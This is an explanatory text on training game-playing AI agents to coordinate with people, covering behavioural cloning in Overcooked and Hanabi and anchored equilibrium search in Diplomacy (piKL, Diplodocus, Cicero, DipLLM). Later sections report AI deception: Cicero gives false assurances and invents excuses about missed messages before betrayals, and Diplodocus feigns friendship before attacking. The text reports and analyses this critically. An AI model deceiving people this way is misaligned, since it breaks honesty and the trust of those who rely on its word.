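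Hanabi has both, and there depth of reasoning explains much less. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) tried to describe human play as a mixture of the five levels of Off-Belief Learning, with weights set by $\tau$. For 20 kinds of situation, they compared convention gaps, which measure how much less often cards fail than a literal reading of the hints predicts. In 16 of them the human gap was larger than every level's, so the fit pushed $\tau$ to the edge of its permitted range without finding a best value. These levels are not exactly those of a cognitive hierarchy, but the players came from a community that teaches its conventions, and someone who has learned a convention doesn't need to derive it during play.

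Turocy estimates that researchers can use the standard method to fit a quantal response equilibrium only for games with up to perhaps 100 strategies. A single turn of Diplomacy has far more.

### Cloning people and training a partner for the clone

*Behavioural cloning* needs no theory of how people reason. It trains a network to give high probability to the action $a$ that a person took in each recorded situation $s$, by maximising $\sum\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ over the records. Designers can then freeze the clone, $\pi_H$, and train an agent $\pi$ to maximise $J(\pi,\pi_H)$, its average score with the clone as partner. Because the clone no longer changes, the agent only has to find a best response to it and does not have to select an equilibrium. BRBot, an agent for Diplomacy, follows this approach.

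Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested the method in a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks have 400 time steps to deliver as many onion soups as they can, for 20 points each. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook and put it in a dish. For each of five kitchens, the team recorded 12 to 17 games between people and split them in half. A clone fitted to one half served as the training partner, and a clone fitted to the other half stood in for a person in simulated tests.

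The agent trained with a clone was compared mainly with two others. One learned by ordinary self-play, and the other trained in a population of three agents, in which copies of the best replaced the worst. Both scored very well with partners of their own type and far worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with a clone did much better with the stand-in, and using the clone itself as the agent usually gave a result in between.

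The team then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | How the agent trained with a clone did with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks get in each other's way | Better than both rivals and than pairs of people |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks must go round the same way | Better than both rivals and than pairs of people |
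| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | The same from one starting position; from the other, training had worked badly |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve soup alone | Less successful, with a poor clone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter beats carrying them round | Less successful, with a poor clone |

Across all the kitchens, the agent trained with a clone scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). These results exclude 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

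Carroll and colleagues describe habits that help explain the scores. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited for soup from it while its human partner filled the other. In Coordination Ring, both rivals relied on players moving in one direction for each part of the job, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The agent trained with a clone used both pots and sometimes followed the person's choice of route. The differences were smaller with people than with the stand-in, probably because people learned the rivals' habits and worked around them. The clone could not adapt like this, so an agent trained with it never learned to make use of a partner's ability to adapt.

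### Errors that people don't make

A clone learns from situations that people reached. One odd move can take it into a situation the records don't cover, where its next move is likely to be worse. The Overcooked clones sometimes walked into each other indefinitely, so the team programmed them to move at random after three steps in the same place.

Clones of strong players also lack the planning behind the moves they copy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that a chess clone trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 predicts 53% of their moves but falls hundreds of rating points short of them. It comes close to their rating only in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. Clones of weak players sometimes seem to play better than the people they imitate, because averaging over many players removes individual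 mistakes.

A best response magnifies such errors, because its training rewards it for finding them. Suppose a risky attack gains 10 if the opponent blunders and loses 1 otherwise. If people blunder 1% of the time, the attack loses 0.89 on average against them. If the clone blunders 20% of the time, the attack gains 1.2 on average in training, so the agent learns to attack.

With a cooperative partner, the danger is that the agent relies on the clone too much. In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start let it do the cooking and never learned to cook well themselves, so the team began with self-play and phased the clone in. Carroll and colleagues also tried a planner that calculated a nearly exact best response. It worked well when it had the right model of its partner. When it planned for one clone and played with the other, the pair often got stuck in a loop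 for the rest of the game, although both clones came from the same pool of human games. (To keep the calculation manageable, neither could move at random, which made loops more likely.)

### Conventions that may not survive copying

A clone can match most human moves and still lose a rare convention that people rely on. Fukushima and Puphal looked for such losses in Hanabi. Experienced players use a move called the *finesse*, in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different one. In 193 cases, just after a colour hint about one card, people played another card that no hint had touched. Taking the hints literally, the chance of failure was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of these cards failed.

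They trained one clone on 1,700 human games and, as a control, another on the same amount of self-play by a level-5 Off-Belief Learning agent. The human clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so they paired each clone with the level-5 agent and counted only the clone's plays. After a colour hint on its newest card, the human clone's convention gap for playing that card was 59.9 percentage points, close to the level-5 agent's 56.8, so it had clearly learned this common convention. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, for rarer plays.

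| Card played | People with people | Human clone with the level-5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| After a colour hint about another card | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| After a rank hint about another card | +41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, never hinted | +48.8 | −32.0 |
| Older card, never hinted | +43.2 | −17.6 |

The control clone kept most of its source's pattern, so Fukushima and Puphal conclude that cloning loses conventions that are rare in the records. Each kind of never-hinted play makes up about 1% of the plays in the games they used.

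The change of partner is another possible explanation. The level-5 agent hardly ever uses the finesse, so even a clone that had learned it perfectly would misread this partner's hints. Real people made the same mistake in the earlier study of the convention gap, where their never-hinted cards also failed more often than a literal reading predicted when the partner was a program. Fukushima and Puphal reply that the control clone had a gap of +2.6 on never-hinted newest cards with the same partner. But the control learned from games without the finesse, so it had no such convention to misapply. A test with human partners could distinguish between the two explanations.

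More data might also help. The correlation between the control clones' pattern and their source's rose from 0.84 with 1,858 training games to 0.92 with 5,000 and 0.97 with 20,000. Fukushima and Puphal did not test the standard Hanabi partners built by Dizdarević and colleagues, which learned from far more human games. Until someone tests those partners, an agent's high score with them is weak evidence that it can handle a finesse.

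### A rough model or none

The usual argument for clones is that an agent trained without one still has a model of people, but a less accurate one. A self-play agent in effect expects its partner to behave like itself. When Carroll and colleagues used each agent to predict what people did in the games with real partners, the clones predicted reasonably well and the self-play and population agents predicted badly. The clones were much worse at predicting real people than at predicting the stand-in, but training agents with the clones still raised scores.

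Results from Hanabi partly support this defence. When paired with the standard two-player partners, a best response to a model cloned from the small public set of human games did much better than self-play, but not as well as Off-Belief Learning, which used no human data.

Some of the benefit of training with a clone in Overcooked may have come from variety. A clone behaves less predictably than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it has to cope with more situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because their population agent did no better than self-play, but that population had only three members. Fictitious Co-Play, with a much more varied population, later scored higher with people than an agent trained with a clone. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played Coordination Ring with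 four agents. Only CoMeDi, which trains on a deliberately varied set of conventions, scored higher with them than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045).

Carroll and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by adding several imperfect clones to a varied population of training partners. They also propose recording people as they play with the current agent and retraining the clone on those games. The new games would cover the situations the agent creates, where the old clone was most likely to be wrong.

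## Equilibrium search anchored to human play

An agent trained against a clone learns to play against fixed opponents, while an agent trained by self-play learns to play against copies of itself. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Facebook AI Research (later Meta AI) used Diplomacy to look for a method between these two. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced their first program, SearchBot, which combines a clone with search.

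The clone, called the blueprint, learned only from the moves of players with above-average ratings in 46,148 online games. On each turn, SearchBot lists the blueprint's most probable combinations of orders for every power, usually five for each unit the power has. It then treats the turn as a small game in which each power picks one combination from its list. To score an outcome, SearchBot has the blueprint play on for two or three movement turns and then estimate the final scores. SearchBot uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium of this game and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium.

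Human data therefore narrow the choice of equilibrium in two ways. Orders that people rarely give seldom reach the lists, and the search assumes that everyone will play as people usually do from the next turn on. Gray and colleagues also checked whether separate runs of the search settle on incompatible plans. They averaged the strategies across runs and found the averages about as close to equilibrium as the individual runs. This suggests that the plans are compatible but doesn't prove it, because incompatible plans can also average to an equilibrium. In the button game, averaging "both left" with "both right" has each person choose by coin toss, which is also an equilibrium.

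SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on the website webDiplomacy and averaged a score of 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, where an equal share is 14.3%. It ranked 17th of 901 players. The top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention then looked for weaknesses in SearchBot and two other programs. In each game, one of them played against six copies of a program. They played 35 games against each program and averaged 39.1% against the older clone DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot.

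No theorem predicted this result. The experts' failure didn't show that SearchBot had no weaknesses, since the human-started agent later did very well among six copies of it. Jacob and colleagues also found that the search made the program much worse than the clone at predicting what people would do.

### A price on unusual moves

Jacob and colleagues' remedy, *piKL*, charges each player for departing from human play. Let $\tau_i$ be player $i$'s *anchor policy*, a clone that stays fixed. Instead of the payoff $u_i$ alone, the player maximises

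$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The second expression is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the player copies the anchor exactly, and it grows as the player puts more probability on actions the anchor rarely chooses. If the player always plays an action that the anchor chooses with probability 0.1, the divergence is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. If the player ever plays an action that the anchor never chooses, the divergence is infinite. The number $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of divergence.

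To find the best strategy, hold the other players fixed and write $u(a)$ for the payoff from action $a$. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help, so the quantity $u(a)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$ must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b\tau(b)\,e^{u(b)/\lambda}}.$$

Each action's weight is its anchor probability multiplied by an exponential reward for its payoff.

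Suppose one action is worth 1.0 and another 0.5, but people choose the better one only 10% of the time. The player's odds of choosing the better action are $\frac{0.1}{0.9}e^{0.5/\lambda}$. At $\lambda=0.1$ this is about 16.5 to 1, a probability of 94%. At $\lambda=1$ the odds are 0.18 to 1, a probability of 15%, barely above the human rate. The two actions are equally likely at a $\lambda$ of about 0.23.

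The penalty also explains why the player doesn't choose the better action 100% of the time at $\lambda=0.1$. Copying the anchor earns 0.55 with no penalty. Always choosing the better action earns 1.0 minus a penalty of 0.23, which leaves 0.77. The 94% mixture earns slightly more than that, 0.776 after its penalty.

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, $\tau$ cancels and the formula becomes the logit rule from quantal response equilibrium. (A large $\lambda$ means few mistakes in the logit rule, but here it means staying close to the anchor.) So piKL keeps the idea that people avoid serious mistakes, but it starts from what they usually do instead of random play.

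In a game, $u(a)$ depends on the other players' actions, and those players are solving the same problem. The program therefore repeats the calculation many times. In each round, it computes how well each action would have done on average against the others' earlier choices and applies a version of the formula to these averages. The method is based on *hedge*, a no-regret algorithm that weights actions exponentially by their past payoffs.

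With a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.1, piKL predicted human orders in Diplomacy about as well as the clone did, and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone in games against six copies of it. With a $\lambda$ of 0.001, it predicted human orders better than unpenalised search and also scored higher. The gain in strength was modest. In a mixed pool of eight agents, piKL averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for regret matching using the same networks.

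Jacob and colleagues found a similar pattern in chess and Go, where standard tree search already contains a penalty of this kind. Adding search to the chess clone of players rated 1900 to 1999 raised its accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3%, and could also make it much stronger. Search with a light penalty seems to supply some of the planning that clones lack.

### What the proofs cover

For any number of players, the divergence between a player's average strategy and the anchor is guaranteed to fall to at most $D/\lambda$ as regret vanishes, where $D$ is an upper bound on the player's payoffs. This limit can be very loose. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, it allows a divergence of 10, and a player could stay within that while always choosing an action that people choose once in 20,000 turns. The theorem doesn't explain why play in the experiments was close to human play.

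In two-player zero-sum games, Jacob and colleagues prove that the average strategies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, with an error proportional to $\lambda$. Bakhtin and colleagues strengthened this result for a later version of the algorithm, showing that the strategies themselves converge, not only their averages, and that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Convergence of the strategies themselves is an improvement over regret matching, which cycles endlessly in the small two-player game solved earlier.

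With seven players, the proofs show only that each player's regret vanishes in the penalised game, which makes the record of play a kind of coarse correlated equilibrium. They don't show that the players' separate strategies form a Nash equilibrium, that the equilibrium is unique, or that an agent is safe playing its part of it.

A penalty can still help players to coordinate. In the button game, suppose people press left 70% of the time, and both partners use this as their anchor. At $\lambda=1$ the only equilibrium has each partner pressing left 81% of the time, so the convention of pressing right is no longer an equilibrium. At $\lambda=0.1$ it is an equilibrium again, because if one partner almost always presses right, the other gains enough by matching to outweigh the penalty. The search may then find either equilibrium, depending on where it starts. A light penalty makes players strong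 but may not settle which convention they choose.

### One λ for other players, another for the agent

*DiL-piKL* (short for "distributional lambda piKL"), introduced by Bakhtin and colleagues, deals with this by separating the agent from the players it models. Each round of the search draws a new $\lambda$ for each modelled player from a range of values, so some stay close to human habits and others mostly pursue payoff. The agent computes an equilibrium for this mixed population, then chooses its own move with a low $\lambda$. The other players are modelled as not knowing that the agent is one of the payoff-seekers, so they play as they would against a typical member of the population.

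In the button game, a partner modelled with $\lambda=1$ presses left 81% of the time, and an agent playing with $\lambda=0.1$ against this partner presses left 99.9% of the time. The partner's play shows the convention because its penalty is heavy, and the agent can follow that convention almost perfectly because its own penalty is light.

Several other methods are special cases:

| λ of the modelled players | λ of the agent | Method |
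|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Behavioural cloning |
| Very high | Zero | Best response to a clone |
| Zero | Zero | Ordinary equilibrium search |
| A range | Low | DiL-piKL |

The modelled players also make fewer blunders than a clone. In the earlier example, an agent learned a risky attack because its clone blundered 20% of the time. Suppose the opponent loses 3 points by blundering and $\lambda$ is 1. The formula multiplies the odds of the blunder by $e^{-3}$, which cuts its probability from 20% to about 1.2%, so the attack is no longer worth the risk.

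Using several values of $\lambda$ helps avoid overdoing this correction. A single low value would predict that people almost never make a very costly mistake, but if some of the modelled players have a high $\lambda$, the agent still allows for such mistakes.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained the agent Diplodocus with DiL-piKL. Its training closely follows DORA's, but replaces regret matching with DiL-piKL and keeps the human anchor fixed throughout. The value network therefore learns what positions are worth when the rest of the game is played competently and in a fairly human way.

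In training, Diplodocus-Low used $\lambda$ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High used 0.01 and 0.1. When playing, both versions modelled the other players with four values from 0.0001 to 0.1 and chose their own moves with 0.0001. On the first turn they used higher values to make their openings more varied and more human-like.

During training, DORA and the agents that only started from human data drifted from human play. Diplodocus-High grew much stronger while still predicting human moves well. In a test with a mixed population of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%. The agent that started from human data and had beaten the SearchBots scored 20%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%.

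### Two hundred games with people

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a No Press tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had six people and one agent, and each of the four agents tested played 50 games. The players knew that an agent was present but not which power it controlled. They were paid by the hour regardless of their results, which reduced the incentive to cheat by colluding. One of the agents, BRBot, was trained like Diplodocus, except that it had no penalty for departing from the clone and assumed that the other players followed the clone.

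The ranks in the table come from a rating that adjusts for the strength of the opponents and the starting power, and they cover the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Participant | Average score | Standard error, in points | Games | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 | 50 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 25% | 6 | 13 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 | 50 | 3 |
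| BRBot | 23% | 4 | 50 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 | 50 | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues warn that, with such large standard errors, the tournament doesn't conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6. The main evidence that Diplodocus is better than BRBot comes from the games between programs, where the gap was about 10 points. DORA's failure is much clearer. It scored 14 points less than Diplodocus-High, almost three times the standard error of the difference, though its search and training were otherwise much the same.

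The contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Each game was supposed to end at random, with a 20% chance per year from 1909 and 40% in 1913. The early endings affected all the players, but the agents had trained for the intended schedule.

Three expert players also reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. They otherwise disagreed sharply. One called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional and another very weak. One rated Diplodocus-High's ability to cooperate as low, and another as very strong in at least one game. Because there were seven games per agent and each expert reviewed different ones, these judgements are weak evidence of which version is the better partner.

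One expert saw BRBot offer support to all its neighbours at once, which gave them no more information than offering it to none. The other two found many of its support orders random or nonsensical. They said DORA picked unnecessary fights and failed to work with its neighbours. An agent can evidently score well by exploiting people's mistakes without being a good ally.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, recalled his games with Diplodocus in *AI Finds A Way*. As Germany, normally a land power, Diplodocus built a navy and left its western border weak. France could have attacked but usually didn't, because a German fleet seemed no threat. As England, Diplodocus once abandoned its whole homeland and later recovered to a very strong position. In another game, it entered one of Zijlstra's home centres, then signalled friendship by building fleets and supporting his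 units where they needed no help. When he began to cooperate and lowered his guard, it attacked him at once.

Zijlstra has since adopted some of its ideas, though he finds its German opening too risky to copy. His account is anecdotal, but it shows that the anchor doesn't confine an agent to human strategies. An agent that can use human signals also doesn't have to honour them.

### How Cicero ties its messages to its moves

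Cicero, introduced in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), extended this approach to Diplomacy with private conversations. Its training dataset contained 125,261 human games, 40,408 of which included a total of 12.9 million messages. A language model that only imitated these messages would have sounded human but might have promised moves that Cicero was not going to make. Cicero therefore chooses its moves first, then writes messages based on them.

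The link between them is an *intent*, a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to. To train the language model, the team labelled every human message with the moves the two players would most probably make if the conversation stopped there. People lie in Diplomacy, so the model that produced these labels learned only from cases where a classifier judged the player truthful. The language model then learned to write each message given its label. On a small test set, 97% of the labels matched the content of the message.

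During play, the process runs as follows.

1. A clone that reads both the board and the conversations predicts what each player is likely to do. These predictions are the anchors.
2. DiL-piKL adjusts them for each player's interests. Cicero does this separately for each other player, using only the conversation the two of them have had, since nobody else can read it.
3. Cicero picks the action that maximises $u(a)+\lambda\log\tau(a)$, with $\lambda=0.003$. This is its own part of the intent.
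4. For the other player's part, it takes the moves that player is reasonably likely to make and picks the one that is best for Cicero.
5. The language model writes candidate messages that fit the intent, and a series of filters rejects bad ones.

Cicero repeats this whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan.

The third step lets Cicero depart considerably from human play. If people would choose one action 100 times less often than another, Cicero will still choose the rarer action if its expected payoff is higher by only $0.003\times\log 100$, or about 0.014.

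Other players' messages affect Cicero's play by changing the anchor. In one position, Cicero played France and proposed ending a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an English withdrawal with 85% probability and pulled back its own fleet. When England answered that it couldn't trust France, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% probability and attacked too. When England agreed on condition that Cicero also gave up its positions in Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew the fleet but left its armies in place. At this stage, Cicero estimates whether keeping a promise would be in the speaker's interest and doesn't use a separate lie detector.

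Simulating conversations during self-play would have taken too much compute, so the team trained a joint anchor on the moves that all seven players made together in human games. Because people who talk to each other coordinate their moves, this anchor preserves some of the effects of their conversations without any messages.

One of Cicero's message filters detects nonsense, and caught 83% of it in a test. Another removes messages that don't fit the intended moves, and caught 65% of those. A third estimates how the recipient would react and blocks messages that would make Cicero's plan less successful, such as one that tells a victim about a coming attack.

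Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice the 12.4% of its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. No player wrote during the games that they suspected a program, though one did afterwards. The website had told its users that it took part in AI research, but the players didn't know that Cicero was in these games.

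### Honesty and the value of the talk

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Their direct evidence is that experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model given neither the intents nor the board state. They acknowledge that Cicero sometimes contradicted its plans.

The design also limits this kind of honesty. An intent covers future turns as well as the current one, but Cicero's planner chooses only the current moves, and a model that imitates people fills in the rest. Cicero therefore hasn't planned the moves it promises for next year. It can also abandon a promise about this turn if it finds a better plan after the next message arrives. A message that matches Cicero's intentions when sent can still mislead a player who relies on it.

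In *AI deception*, a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues (2024) disputed the description of Cicero as honest. In one example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would help defend those waters. Such examples show that false assurances got past the filters, but not how often.

Zijlstra recalls a subtler problem that arose when Cicero meant to betray a player. All the candidate messages were honest about the plan, so the filter for strategic value rejected them and Cicero stopped writing. On the next turn, it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time and claimed that it would otherwise have changed its orders. People often accepted this excuse, at least the first time. Zijlstra thinks Cicero picked it up from human players, who often write something similar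 after a silence. The training tied messages to planned moves, and an excuse about a missed message isn't a statement about moves.

The league results also don't show how much Cicero's conversation, as opposed to its planning, contributed to its success. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) confirms that Cicero can win most of its games but concludes that it has not mastered communication and persuasion. The paper judges that people are still better at several skills Cicero needs, including keeping its words consistent with its actions and using talk to persuade, deceive and negotiate.

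Cicero's designers concede part of this, acknowledging that it considered how a message would affect the current turn but not how it might change a relationship over the rest of the game. Diplodocus, which uses similar planning but sends no messages, did about as well against human opponents. The players and rules were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the view that planning accounted for most of Cicero's success. The rapid format may also have helped Cicero, since players had little time to probe its mistakes.

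### The same target for a language model

Anchored search is slow, and its training takes a lot of compute. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to produce similar moves directly. The model chooses orders one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already given, so it never compares all possible combinations. They proved that a strategy built this way can match the piKL formula exactly. For training data, they let DipNet play games, used piKL to evaluate the moves, and gave more weight to moves with better evaluations.

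Breaking up the decision mattered as much as the training. Against six DipNets, the full agent scored 29.4%, compared with 9.9% without the training and 0.8% when it was trained but chose all its orders at once.

In a population of five programs, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. These were No Press games without people, so they did not test Cicero's conversation, and neither program searched during play. In a separate test with Cicero's search switched on, DipLLM still won more than an equal share of games against six Ciceros. Xu and colleagues say DipLLM needed only 1.5% of Cicero's training data, but they estimated Cicero's amount from its use of graphics processors. DipLLM also learned from games played by DipNet, which had learned from people. These results show that a language model can learn anchored play from relatively little data once the anchor exists, but not yet that people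 would find it a good partner.

### What the anchor costs

All of these programs depend on a large archive of human play. Diplomacy has one because enthusiasts have played it online for years. For a new game, or for most kinds of practical cooperation, nobody has tens of thousands of records. When only a few records exist, methods that use no human data may work better, as Off-Belief Learning did in Hanabi.

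The agent also inherits human weaknesses from the anchor. If people choose a move once in a million turns, the penalty for playing it every time is $\lambda\log(10^6)$, or about $13.8\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.1$ this is 1.38, which exceeds the difference between a total loss and an outright win on a scale from 0 to 1, so a modelled player would never adopt the move. At Diplodocus's own $\lambda$ of 0.0001 the penalty is negligible. A low $\lambda$ therefore removes most human prejudices from the agent's play, as Zijlstra's examples suggest, but only for moves on its candidate list. SearchBot's list comes entirely from its clone, so it can't find a good move that the clone would never generate.

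A clone's errors are harder to correct, because the penalty discourages departures from them just as it does from real human habits. If cloning has lost a rare convention, as may have happened with the finesse in Hanabi, the anchor gives that convention a low probability, and the search will predict it only if the payoff is large. An anchor trained on the players of one website also biases the agent toward their customs when it plays with other groups. Because the anchor stays fixed, it can't adapt to people who change their play after meeting the agent.

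No theory determines what $\lambda$ should be. Its meaning depends on the units of payoff, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. In Diplomacy, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 matched the clone's accuracy in predicting people, while 0.001 produced stronger play. DiL-piKL replaces the single number with a range, but designers must still choose the range, the agent's own value and, in Diplodocus's case, separate values for the first turn. The tournament was too small to distinguish between Diplodocus's two versions. For a new game, designers would have to tune these numbers by testing agents with people, or with stand-ins whose resemblance to people is uncertain.
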